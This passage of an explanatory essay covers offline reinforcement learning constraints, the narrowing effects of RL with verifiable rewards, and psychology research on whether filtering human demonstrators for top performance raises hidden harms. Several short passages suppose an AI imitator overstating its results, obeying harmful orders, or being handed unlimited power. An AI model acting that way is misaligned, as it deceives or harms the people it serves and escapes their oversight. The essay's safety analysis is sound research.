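Most methods learn to estimate the total future reward of each action and favour actions with high estimates. These estimates are reliable only for actions like those in the log, so a system that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an action whose reward it has overestimated. The errors also spread, because each estimate depends on estimates for the situations that follow. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard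 algorithm on a log of expert control of a simulated running robot. The algorithm predicted large positive rewards while its actual scores were negative, and more data didn't help. Researchers therefore restrict the learned policy to actions for which the log provides some evidence.

### Close to the log, or merely inside it

Let P be the behaviour policy's distribution and Q the learned policy's. A *density constraint* limits the distance between them:

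D(Q, P) ≤ ε,

where D is a measure such as KL divergence. This is the field's counterpart of the typicality reading. A *support constraint* only rules out actions that the behaviour policy rarely or never takes:

Q(a) = 0 whenever P(a) ≤ ε.

In the second formula ε is a small probability, and the learned policy can take any action above it as often as it likes.

Suppose a robot learns from warehouse workers who stack boxes in the best way 5 per cent of the time. Under a density constraint that lets no action become more than twice as common, the robot can do so at most 10 per cent of the time. Under a support constraint with a cut-off of 1 per cent, it can do so every time. Kumar and colleagues describe a more extreme case where the behaviour policy acts almost at random. Any policy close to it must also act almost at random, even if the log contains enough information to learn an excellent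 one.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a theorem. If the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 2ε, then

learned policy's return ≤ behaviour policy's return + 2R√ε / (1 − γ)².

R is the largest single-step reward, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The bound is loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can get a total reward above 10, yet the theorem already allows an improvement of 10 at a KL divergence of 0.005. It therefore constrains only policies that are almost exact copies. Benchmark results are better evidence that staying close to poor data hurts performance.

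### From closeness to support

Kumar and colleagues proposed the support constraint as a compromise. Allowing more policies makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but also lets the system reach situations that the log barely covers. A single number, ε, controls this trade-off. Their algorithm, BEAR, compared small samples of actions from the two policies instead of estimating P directly. In practice, this roughly tested whether the policies had the same support.

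*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes SPOT, a method that trains a separate model to estimate how probable each action is under the behaviour policy, then penalises the learned policy for choosing improbable actions. A strict constraint would require every chosen action to exceed a probability cut-off in every situation. That is too many conditions to enforce, so SPOT requires only that the average log-probability of the chosen actions be high enough.

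Averaging weakens the constraint so much that a system can meet it while taking an action that, for a safety claim, might as well be outside the support. With 100 situations and a cut-off of 1 per cent, a system that chooses actions that each have probability 0.5 in 99 situations can choose one with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ in the last, and the average still clears the cut-off.

*Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines logs in which behaviour varies much more in some situations than in others. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when joining a motorway some merge quickly and safely while others hesitate or merge dangerously. A density constraint of the same strength everywhere is either too strict for merging or too loose for red lights.

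In one experiment, a maze had narrow corridors, where the logged behaviour was consistent, and wide rooms, where it was erratic. Two density-constrained methods got stuck in the rooms because they copied the aimless movements there. With weaker constraints, they hit the corridor walls. The researchers' own method, ReDS, approximates a support constraint by lowering the estimated value of actions that are common in the log but work badly. It reached the goal 80 per cent of the time.

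On larger mazes with newly collected logs, ReDS scored 73 and 53 on the two noisiest logs, while the density-constrained method it was built on scored 55 and 42. On two less noisy logs, ReDS scored 74 and 45, and the density-constrained method scored 73 and 50. BEAR scored zero on all four. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that density constraints had done better than support constraints on the field's standard benchmark, where behaviour varies more evenly. The advantage of a support constraint therefore depends on the data and on how well a method implements it.

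The goal was a driving policy "as good as the best human in each situation", which would drive better than any one person. Selecting the best human behaviour at each step makes the whole trajectory far rarer than any of its parts.

### The methods of 2025 and 2026

SPOT's penalty still favours common actions over rare ones inside the support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes this preference with a method called OSC, which applies a fixed penalty to actions below the cut-off and none to actions above it. This makes OSC the closest of these methods to a pure support reading. The paper illustrates the difference with a grid that has only one safe path, along which the behaviour policy chooses the right move less and less often. SPOT followed the path while the right move was common, then switched to the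 more common wrong move.

Mao and colleagues' method, ANQ, allows any action within a set distance of a recorded one, instead of estimating probabilities. It sets a larger distance around poor actions, where there is more to gain from searching. But an action near a recorded one may still be one that nobody would take. If drivers steer five degrees left or right around a fallen branch, a radius of five degrees allows driving straight into it. Mao and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the allowed region closely matches the true support, but only to within the chosen distance.

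Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the constraints on a single scale. In simplified form, their solution is

Q(a) ∝ P(a)ʷ × exp(v(a)),

where v(a) is the estimated value of an action. At w = 0, P matters only through its support. At w = 1, the formula is the exponential weighting described earlier. Above 1, it increasingly favours actions that were already common.

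Suppose people take one action 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and the rare action's estimated value is higher by 3. The learned policy takes the rare action 95 per cent of the time at w = 0, 17 per cent at w = 1, and 0.2 per cent at w = 2. The actions and their estimated values are the same in each case, and both actions remain in the support.

Han and colleagues' algorithm, ACPO, adjusts w during training. It typically raises w early, when the value estimates are poor, and lowers it as the estimates improve. On six tasks, ACPO did better than versions with w fixed at zero, one or a very high value.

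The table gives total scores on D4RL, the standard benchmark. Each total is the sum of one score per log, where roughly 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The locomotion tasks reward simulated robots for moving forward, and AntMaze rewards a four-legged robot for reaching a goal.

| Method | Restriction on the learned policy | Locomotion (9 logs) | AntMaze (6 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
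| Plain imitation | Copies the log | 466.7 | 91.6 |
| TD3+BC (2021) | Density | 677.4 | 120.2 |
| IQL (2021) | Learns only from recorded actions | 692.4 | 378.6 |
| BEAR (2019) | Support, judged from small samples | 308.8 | 142.0 |
| SPOT (2022) | Support, on average | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| OSC (2025) | Support, with no preference inside it | 818.2 | 374.3 |
| ANQ (2025) | Within a set distance of a recorded action | 808.2 | 441.6 |
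| ACPO (2026) | Between support and density | 802.7 | 432.0 |

These figures come from tables by Gao, Mao, Han and their colleagues. On locomotion, the three newest methods are too close to rank, because OSC's results varied by about 21 points between training runs. All three are well ahead of TD3+BC, while BEAR does worse than plain imitation. ACPO also scored a total of 512, against 449 for the next best method, on seven tasks from NeoRL2, a newer benchmark modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare.

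### Someone has to set the cut-off

None of these methods uses the literal support, meaning every action with a probability above zero. It can't be determined from a finite log, and value estimates for very rare actions are unreliable anyway. BEAR and OSC use a probability cut-off, at least in theory, and SPOT and ACPO use a limit on the average log-probability. ANQ uses a distance. ReDS has no explicit cut-off, but it needs a penalty weight that has much the same effect. ACPO chooses w automatically, but only to meet a limit its developers have already set.

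When Gao and colleagues set OSC's cut-off too loosely, it let in rare actions with badly estimated values, and performance fell. Setting it too tightly excluded some of the best actions. Errors in estimating P have similar effects. Han and colleagues tried two estimators, and one gave too high a probability to actions they had deliberately moved away from the log. ACPO did noticeably worse with that estimator on two of the walking-robot logs.

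A cut-off also limits how much more common an action can become. If every permitted action has a probability of at least 1 per cent, no single choice can have a density ratio above 100. But OSC's developers chose their cut-off to maximise reward, and a developer worried about hidden harm might need a very different one.

The benchmark scores measure only the task reward and not hidden harm, so they can't answer that question. The locomotion and AntMaze logs also come from software rather than people, so they contain no evidence about what else changes when a system always acts like the best human in the log.

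### Reasoning models with checkable answers

The second area is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Developers start with a language model, called the base model, and let it attempt problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. A program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

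The literal support can't settle this dispute, because a language model gives every string some probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses *empirical support*, the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a question enters the empirical support with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ after n attempts, so chance partly determines which questions are included. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a question with no successes in 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate as high as about one in 2,700.

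They gave base and trained models the same questions and between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts at each, depending on the benchmark and model. "Gained" questions are those only the trained model solved, and "lost" questions are those only the base model solved.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
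| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Chance could easily explain the difference for the Phi-4 model, since a model that very rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of attempts and not in another. But chance can't plausibly explain a difference as large as 175 losses against 48 gains.

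Training did make the models much more reliable. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12 per cent for the base model to 96 per cent for ProRL-1.5B-v1, but the base model also solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, the same training raised the single-attempt rate from 4 to 28 per cent, but within 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 per cent of the questions and the trained model only 30 per cent.

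These losses are surprising because pure pass-or-fail selection makes every correct answer more common. Wu and colleagues prove that it therefore can't lower the expected success rate for any number of attempts, so real training must differ from pure selection. One likely reason for the losses is that the same network answers every question, so a change that helps with some questions can hurt with others.

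Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a base model on the same mathematics dataset, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by RLVR. With 256 attempts per question, RLVR reduced the number of questions solved on four of six benchmarks, while imitation reduced it on none. On the Minerva benchmark, the RLVR model solved 41 per cent of questions on the first attempt, compared with 36 per cent for the imitation model. After 256 attempts, the RLVR model had solved 55 per cent and the imitation model 67 per cent.

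The narrowing can be hard to detect from individual word choices. During training, the average entropy of ProRL's next-token predictions rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. (Entropy is higher when probability is spread over more options.) A developer who monitored only next-token entropy would have concluded that the model was becoming more varied.

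### Can long training reach something new?

Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), argue that it can, especially in domains where the base model is weak. Four of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which includes some evidence for this view.

The clearest case is boxnet, a puzzle task. The trained model solved 49 per cent of the questions within 16,384 attempts, and the base model solved 35 per cent. Doubling the attempts from 8,192 had raised the base model's score by only about one percentage point, so it was not close to catching up. On arc_1d, which involves transforming rows of digits, the trained model solved 68 per cent within 2,048 attempts and the base model 57 per cent. On a harder set of graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model solved 88 per cent on the first attempt and the base model solved none. But the base model reached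 90 per cent after 4,096 attempts, so training here seems mostly to have made existing solutions easier to find.

Wu and colleagues suggest that training may teach a model to combine skills it already has but uses unreliably. Being reliable on each step can make a one-in-a-million result common, as with the experts who made 20 good choices in a row. The base model would almost certainly not produce such a result in 16,384 attempts, so the result would be new by any practical test, even though the base model often took each of the steps. The researchers also suggest that training helped the model put its answers in the required format. Where they could, they corrected for this by accepting the base model's answers in other formats.

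The counts shouldn't be treated as final for other reasons too. The tests mostly check only the final answer, so with thousands of attempts a base model may get some questions right by faulty reasoning. Other researchers have found that RLVR looks better when the reasoning must also be correct. More training also doesn't reliably bring more gains. The second version of ProRL gained 12 more questions than the first, but also lost 12 more. In a separate run with another algorithm, the share of olympiad problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 88 to 80 per cent over 300 training steps.

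The gains on boxnet are few, but they matter for an imitator of people because they show that selection can make a system routinely do things that would never appear in thousands of samples from its starting point. Here those things were correct solutions. The same process could make a harmful combination of ordinary steps routine, but these experiments didn't test for that. ProRL's base model had also learned from another AI system's worked solutions, so it wasn't a direct imitator of people to begin with.

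### Effects on a task that the reward ignores

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (August 2026), Wei, Su and colleagues trained two base models on mathematics, with a reward for correct answers. They then tested how well the models followed instructions about things like length and format, which the reward ignored. They measured the average success rate on one attempt (pass@1) and the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts (best@32).

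| Model | Benchmark | Change in pass@1 | Change in best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +0.065 | −0.098 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +0.032 | −0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +0.079 | −0.114 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +0.016 | −0.037 |

The models followed instructions more often on average, but there were more prompts on which they never succeeded. Suppose a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time on each of two prompts. If training makes it always succeed on one and always fail on the other, its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 10 to 50 per cent, while its average chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts (best@32) falls from 97 to 50 per cent. Wei and colleagues found this kind of split in their data, but they trained each model only once per configuration, so another run might give different figures.

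This is the closest either area comes to measuring hidden harm. Selection changed how well the model followed instructions, even though the reward did not measure this. Average instruction-following improved, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the prompts on which the model now always failed. But these were failures to use the requested format, not harms such as fraud or theft, and the researchers could measure them because they had a checker.

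Training in the other direction did more damage. When Wei and colleagues rewarded instruction-following, the models solved fewer mathematics problems within 32 attempts and increasingly began with an answer instead of working through the problem. On competition mathematics problems, the trained models' most common first word was one to which the base models gave an average probability of only 1.9 and 0.4 per cent. The trained and base models differed most at the first word, 10 to 107 times as much as in the middle of the response. When the trained models were forced to begin as the base model would, their success in mathematics rose again, so they had kept at least some of the ability but rarely started in a way that used it.

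The narrowing also made later training harder. The algorithm learns by comparing successes and failures on the same problem, so it can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. When mathematics training followed instruction training, the share of such problems fell from 33.6 to 1.6 per cent within 20 steps.

Wei and colleagues also tested a density constraint. They trained a model that had already learned mathematics to follow instructions, and penalised its KL divergence from a reference model during this training. Weak penalties only delayed the decline in mathematics. The strongest penalty largely prevented it but gave the smallest improvement in following instructions.

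## How do people at the extremes differ from typical people in trustworthiness and risk?

A filter that keeps the top one per cent of demonstrations makes a hidden harm 100 times as common only if the people who cause it also score well. Psychologists, economists and criminologists have evidence on whether they do, but most of it is about ordinary employees and students.

### Selecting for one trait shifts the others

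Selecting people on one trait also shifts the group's average on any trait correlated with it. Suppose skill and trustworthiness both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with each measured in standard deviations from the average. The *correlation* between them, r, is zero if they are unrelated, 1 if they rise exactly in step, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. The most skilled 1 per cent are at least 2.33 standard deviations above average in skill, and their mean is 2.67. Their average trustworthiness is therefore r × 2.67.

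With r at −0.1, the top 1 per cent in skill are about a quarter of a standard deviation less trustworthy than everyone else, which few colleagues would notice. The difference is much larger at the untrustworthy extreme. About 0.135 per cent of all people are more than three standard deviations below average in trustworthiness. The table shows what share of the top 1 per cent in skill these "very untrustworthy" people make up.

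| Correlation between skill and trustworthiness | Average trustworthiness of the top 1% in skill | Very untrustworthy people among them | Compared with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.67 | 13.5% | 100 times |
| −0.3 | −0.80 | 1.1% | 8 times |
| −0.1 | −0.27 | 0.30% | 2.2 times |
| 0 | 0 | 0.135% | the same |
| +0.1 | +0.27 | 0.05% | 0.4 times |
| +0.3 | +0.80 | 0.004% | 0.03 times |

The filter reaches its maximum of 100 only if the correlation is perfectly negative. A correlation of −0.1, which is weak even by the standards of personality research, still more than doubles the share of very untrustworthy people, while a correlation of +0.3 almost eliminates them.

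### Why the bell curve is weakest in the tails

The calculation assumes that the same relationship holds across the whole population, including its extremes. A small group that breaks the pattern has little effect on the correlation but can dominate the top scores. In the earlier example of ten fraudulent reports among 10,000, the correlation between honesty and score is only about −0.11 if the scores follow a bell curve. According to the table, selecting the top one per cent should slightly more than double the rate of fraud. The filter actually multiplies the rate by 100, because all ten fraudulent reports are at the very top.

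Studying top performers directly doesn't easily solve the problem. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, argue that studies of experts often miss real relationships because the experts in them cover a narrow range. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of 0.3 across the population shrinks to about 0.10 within the top 1 per cent, and one of −0.1 shrinks to about −0.03. A researcher would need about 8,000 experts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the weaker correlation.

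### A few people do most of the harm

Violent crime is a well-documented case. In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) used national registers to follow nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. The study counted their convictions from 1973 to 2004 for violent crimes other than sexual offences.

| Violent convictions | Share of people | Share of all violent convictions | Average per person |
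|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 2.9% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.9% | 43.4% | 4.7 |
| 11 or more | 0.1% | 19.8% | 16.5 |

The population averaged about 0.1 convictions per person, so people in the last row had nearly 170 times as many. A developer who could identify and exclude everyone with three or more convictions would discard 1 per cent of the people and 63 per cent of the convictions. But much violence never leads to a conviction, and if police watch known offenders more closely, the figures overstate how concentrated violence is.

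The Swedish figures also complicate the typicality reading, because the typical Swede has no violent convictions but the average rate includes the acts of the most violent. An imitator that matched the average rate would be more violent than 96 per cent of the people it copied. Someone who wants a system to behave like a typical person may want it to match the median person, since the median is much safer than the mean for rare harms.

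Favouring people with good school records would probably make an imitator less violent. Among people with 11 or more violent convictions, 8.6 per cent had a grade missing at the end of compulsory school, which usually meant heavy truancy, compared with 1.0 per cent of non-offenders matched for age and sex.

A few people also tell a large share of all lies. In *A few prolific liars in Japan*, Daiku, Serota and Levine (2021) asked 305 students how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The 11 per cent who reported six or more told 59 per cent of the lies, and one student reported 150 of the 904. After the researchers dropped students who doubted their own count, 7 per cent told 47 per cent of the lies. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) found a similar pattern in a national survey of 1,000 adults, where 60 per cent reported no lies that day and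 5 per cent told almost half. Both studies depend on people reporting their own lies honestly, and both count white lies along with serious ones.

In remarks reported by the British Psychological Society, Serota and Levine describe frequent liars as "a population that needs to be studied independently of everyday liars". If they are right, lying is closer to the fraud example than to the bell curve. Frequent liars may also be unusually good at lying. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* found that people who rated themselves as good liars also reported telling more lies. If these self-ratings are accurate, a filter for persuasive writing or successful sales calls could favour frequent liars.

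The rarer a harm is, the more a filter can multiply its rate. If 40 per cent of people would lie for a few dollars, no filter can make such lies more than two and a half times as common. But if one person in 1,000 commits a fifth of all violent crime, a filter that selected only those people would multiply violence by more than 100. A developer who filters therefore has more reason to worry about serious faults that hardly anyone has than about petty ones that most people share.

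### Skill and good work

Among ordinary employees, good work and trustworthiness seem to go together. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people. The dark triad consists of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). People with more Machiavellian or psychopathic traits did their jobs worse. *Is the dark triad always detrimental to firm performance?* describes these effects on performance as small, and the links between all three traits and misconduct at work as moderate.

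A filter for job performance should therefore remove people who are, on average, slightly more manipulative and callous than those it keeps, which puts it in the lower half of the correlation table. But the evidence can miss successful manipulators, because they may look like good performers and escape any record of misconduct. They are also the ones most likely to pass a filter.

Experiments on cheating also find weak links with personality. In *Dark personality traits and deception*, 751 people reported how many number puzzles they had solved, and the researchers classed the 74 who claimed more than 13 as liars. The liars scored higher on all three dark traits and on sadism, but the correlations were only between 0.10 and 0.16, and even the strongest explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in who lied. *Manipulating the odds* reports four studies, two of which found the expected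 link between Machiavellianism and cheating.

Intelligence appears to help people cooperate when cooperation benefits them. In laboratory experiments that Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published in 2019, people played games in which the same two players met repeatedly. Groups with high scores on an intelligence test came to cooperate much more than groups with low scores, especially where taking a quick gain would lose a player more in later rounds. This result favours skilled demonstrators, but such cooperation depends partly on the prospect of meeting again, so it is weaker evidence about what intelligent people do when nobody can retaliate.

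The very best performers may also differ from excellent ones. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on top performers in science, sport, music and other fields. World-class performers had practised a wider range of disciplines than peers just below them, and had improved more gradually in their early years. The review is about how people develop skill, not how honest they are, but it is a reason to be careful about extending a trend from good performers to the best.

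### People who rise to influence

A developer might instead select for influence, such as by favouring the writing of chief executives or people with many followers. The evidence for this is less reassuring, because the traits that help people gain power don't always help them use it well.

A 2019 meta-analysis of 92 datasets by Landay, Harms and a colleague found mostly weak correlations between psychopathy and leadership, according to Medical News Today. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they did, and their employees strongly disliked them. The link with becoming a leader depends on how one measures leadership. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator* notes that psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership positions people had held but not with how far their peers saw them as informal leaders. Selecting people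 by job title could therefore bring in more psychopathic traits than selecting them by their colleagues' opinion.

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) found that narcissists were more likely to emerge as leaders, an advantage that their extraversion could explain. They rated themselves as more effective than other leaders, but their supervisors, subordinates and peers didn't rate them any higher. A developer who scored demonstrators on self-reported achievements would therefore favour narcissists, but could avoid this by using other people's ratings.

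Both meta-analyses also found signs that leaders do best with a moderate amount of the trait, so a filter for effective leadership might remove both the most and the least psychopathic people. Landay and Harms suggest that some boldness helps a leader make hard decisions in uncertain times. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of research on dark traits in organisations, similarly distinguishes boldness, which studies link to effective leadership, from other psychopathic traits, which predict abusive supervision and unethical decisions. It warns that most of the research relies on one-time surveys in which people describe themselves.

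### Extreme success, luck and risk

Many filters select for results such as profit, sales or views, and results vary far more than ability does. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5 per cent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1 per cent stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author. A developer who copies the people behind such results needs to know whether they are unusually able, lucky or willing to take risks.

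Cognitive ability seems to explain less of the difference in earnings at the top than lower down. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, linked the wages of 59,000 Swedish men to cognitive tests they had taken for military service. Higher earners generally scored higher, but above €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the study covered only Swedish men and measured only cognitive skills, so other abilities may still distinguish top earners.

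In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu proposed a model in which the most successful people can be less able on average than the second most successful. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that success in this model depends on both ability and how strongly early success breeds more success. If the strength of this reinforcement varies much more than ability does, the most extreme results go mainly to people with a lucky start and strong reinforcement.

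For example, suppose 950 of 1,000 songs sell in proportion to the singer's talent, while 50 go viral regardless of talent and outsell the rest. A filter that keeps the top 5 per cent by sales selects the 50 viral songs, whose singers have only average talent. The next 50 songs by sales come from the most talented of the other singers.

Liu and Tsay describe a study that fits the model. It covered 8,297 acts in the American music charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

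Extreme results can also be a sign of risk-taking. Liu and Tsay trace this idea to a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which the winner among very many competitors is likely to be the one whose results vary most, whatever their average. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 fund managers are cautious, with annual returns that average 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The other 100 gamble, and their returns average zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a given year, gamblers will produce nearly all of the ten best results. An imitator of those ten would earn nothing on average and, about one year in six, would lose more than 20 per cent of its clients' money, which a cautious manager would almost never do.

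Longer records help only partly. If the developer ranks the same managers by their average over ten independent years, gamblers still make up about 70 per cent of the top 1 per cent. A filter that kept the top half would do much better, because most gamblers would fall into the bottom half.

Persistence through many rounds of selection isn't a reliable sign of ability either. Liu and Tsay cite another of March's models, from 1977, in which each round removes the least skilled until the survivors differ so little that chance decides who advances. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues, in a model where performance is skill plus noise and skill is unrelated to risk-taking. Someone with one enormous stroke of luck that carries over from round to round could outlast many people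 with more skill.

Human scoring may make the problem worse. In *Bold or reckless?*, 555 people each used 100-point scales to rate one employee who had taken a risk at work and one who had avoided it. They rated successful risk-takers 21 points more competent than risk-avoiders. They also rated failed risk-takers 3 points more competent than risk-avoiders and liked them 5 points more, despite thinking them more foolish. If reviewers of demonstrations react the same way, they will somewhat favour risky behaviour even when they can see it failed.

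None of these studies found that very successful people are less honest. But an honest imitator can still do great harm if it is reckless.

### Exceptional altruists

Filtering seems most likely to improve trustworthiness when it selects for kindness. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) compared 347 exceptional altruists with 207 ordinary people. The altruists included medal-winning rescuers, humanitarian aid workers, and people who had donated a kidney, part of their liver or bone marrow.

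The clearest difference was in *honesty-humility*, a personality trait. People who score low on it are more prone to greed, cheating and manipulation. Five of the six groups of altruists scored higher on it than the ordinary people. The exception was the liver donors, a group of only 12. The result held when Rhoads and colleagues compared the altruists with matched samples from a database of 347,192 people.

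The researchers also gave 275 of the participants choices between keeping money and giving it up for someone else. People usually give up less for those they are less close to, and a simple formula describes the decline:

v = V₀ / (1 + kN).

Here N is the other person's place on a list of the 100 people closest to the participant, v is the amount the participant would give up, V₀ is the starting amount, and k measures how quickly generosity fades as N increases. If V₀ is 80 dollars, someone with a k of 0.05 would give up about 13 dollars for the hundredth person, and someone with a k of 0.01 would give up 40. Four of the six groups had a lower k than the ordinary people, and the other two, the rescuers and marrow donors, did not differ clearly from the ordinary people.

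*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 58 similar people who had not. The donors were more supportive of helping everyone impartially, but no more supportive of harming some people to benefit others. Their moral thinking was broadly the opposite of the pattern found in psychopathy.

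These studies are small and rely heavily on questionnaires, and the altruists came through organisations that often select people by age and health. The studies also don't show what an altruist would do with great power. But they do give a reason to expect that selecting people for verified, self-sacrificing kindness would also select for honesty. Two groups of about 200 American adults failed to predict which traits would set the altruists apart, so developers should test such expectations rather than rely on intuition.

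### Are typical people a safe standard?

Typical people are not especially honest when a lie pays and nobody can check, so copying them may not be a safe alternative to filtering for success. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments covering 44,050 choices. In one common design, people flip a coin in private and win money if they report the right side. Researchers can't tell who lied, but they can estimate how many did by comparing the share of reported wins with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In three of the studies in *Manipulating the odds*, 68 per cent of 1,224 people claimed to have won, which implies that about 36 per cent of the losers lied.

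In the experiments that Gerlach and colleagues combined, 42 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women lied. The rate was 49 per cent in laboratories and 26 per cent in field experiments, and it fell slightly with age. The researchers found strong signs of publication bias, so the published results are probably not a fair sample of all results. The research blog Data Colada objected that even coin-flip studies differ too much from one another for an average to be meaningful. The safest conclusion is that a large minority of people lie in such situations, and that its size depends on the set-up.

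Most of these lies are small. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* describes a test in which any claim to have solved a puzzle was false. About 55 per cent of 282 people claimed to have solved at least one. Three quarters of those who lied claimed three or fewer, and nobody claimed the maximum of ten. An imitator that behaved typically would therefore overstate its results fairly often, but usually not by much.

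Ordinary people can also do serious harm when someone in authority tells them to. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter ordered 40 men to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the men were told they were real, and 26 of them continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a milder version that Dariusz Doliński and colleagues ran in Poland and published in 2017, 72 of 80 people continued to the last of ten shock buttons.

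Some of Milgram's participants doubted that the shocks were real, so the figures may overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. Obedience also varied with the situation, falling to about a fifth of participants when the experimenter gave the orders by telephone. Even so, an imitator that takes instructions from a user is in much the same position as Milgram's participants. If it behaves like a typical person, it may carry out harmful orders that a less typical, more independent person would refuse.

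### Situations unlike any in the record

The experiments lasted about an hour and involved small sums or fake shocks, whereas an advanced AI system could face situations that no person has ever been in. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, uses the term *human safety problems* for the ways people themselves may be unsafe. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs very different from their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. New technology could give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that their moral development can't keep up. Their values might then give nearly random answers.

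This is a problem for the typicality reading even if the imitation is perfect. A system that does exactly what a typical person would do in an unprecedented situation is only as safe as that person would be, and nobody knows how safe that is. Laws, colleagues and the fear of getting caught shape most of the good behaviour in the record. A person who could act at enormous speed, or whom nobody could punish, would lack those restraints, and so would a faithful copy.

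The same uncertainty affects filtered imitators, but the choice of demonstrators may matter more in strange situations than in familiar ones. Rhoads and colleagues point to evidence that stable personality differences best predict behaviour when people have no strong norms to follow. In a shop or an office, custom makes honest and dishonest people behave alike much of the time. Where no custom applies, they could act very differently, so selecting demonstrators for honesty could help most in those situations, and selecting them for ruthlessness could do the most damage.

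Unlimited power is the extreme case. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, asked how people would feel about a human as an all-powerful dictator of the universe, and answered, "Not great." The danger comes largely from the position itself, so making its holder more human does little to remove it. Carlsmith therefore thinks that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely rather than try to build one that could safely rule.

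Carlsmith also distinguishes everyday ethics from being "dictator-ready". An AI system might behave better than many average humans in daily life without being fit for unlimited power, and so might a kind neighbour. The studies of lying, leadership and altruism cover everyday conduct or single brave acts, so even the most favourable of them can't show that anyone is ready for absolute power.

Developers can reduce the problem by making fewer changes at once. Carlsmith gives the example of a person whose brain runs as a computer simulation. It would be wise to get to know that person well before giving them an important job, and to avoid giving them an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day they start. Filtering an imitator for exceptional performance and then immediately giving it unfamiliar powers would repeat that mistake, because the tests on the unfiltered imitator would no longer apply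 to the system with those powers.

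## What does a language model learn when rare human behaviour is favoured?

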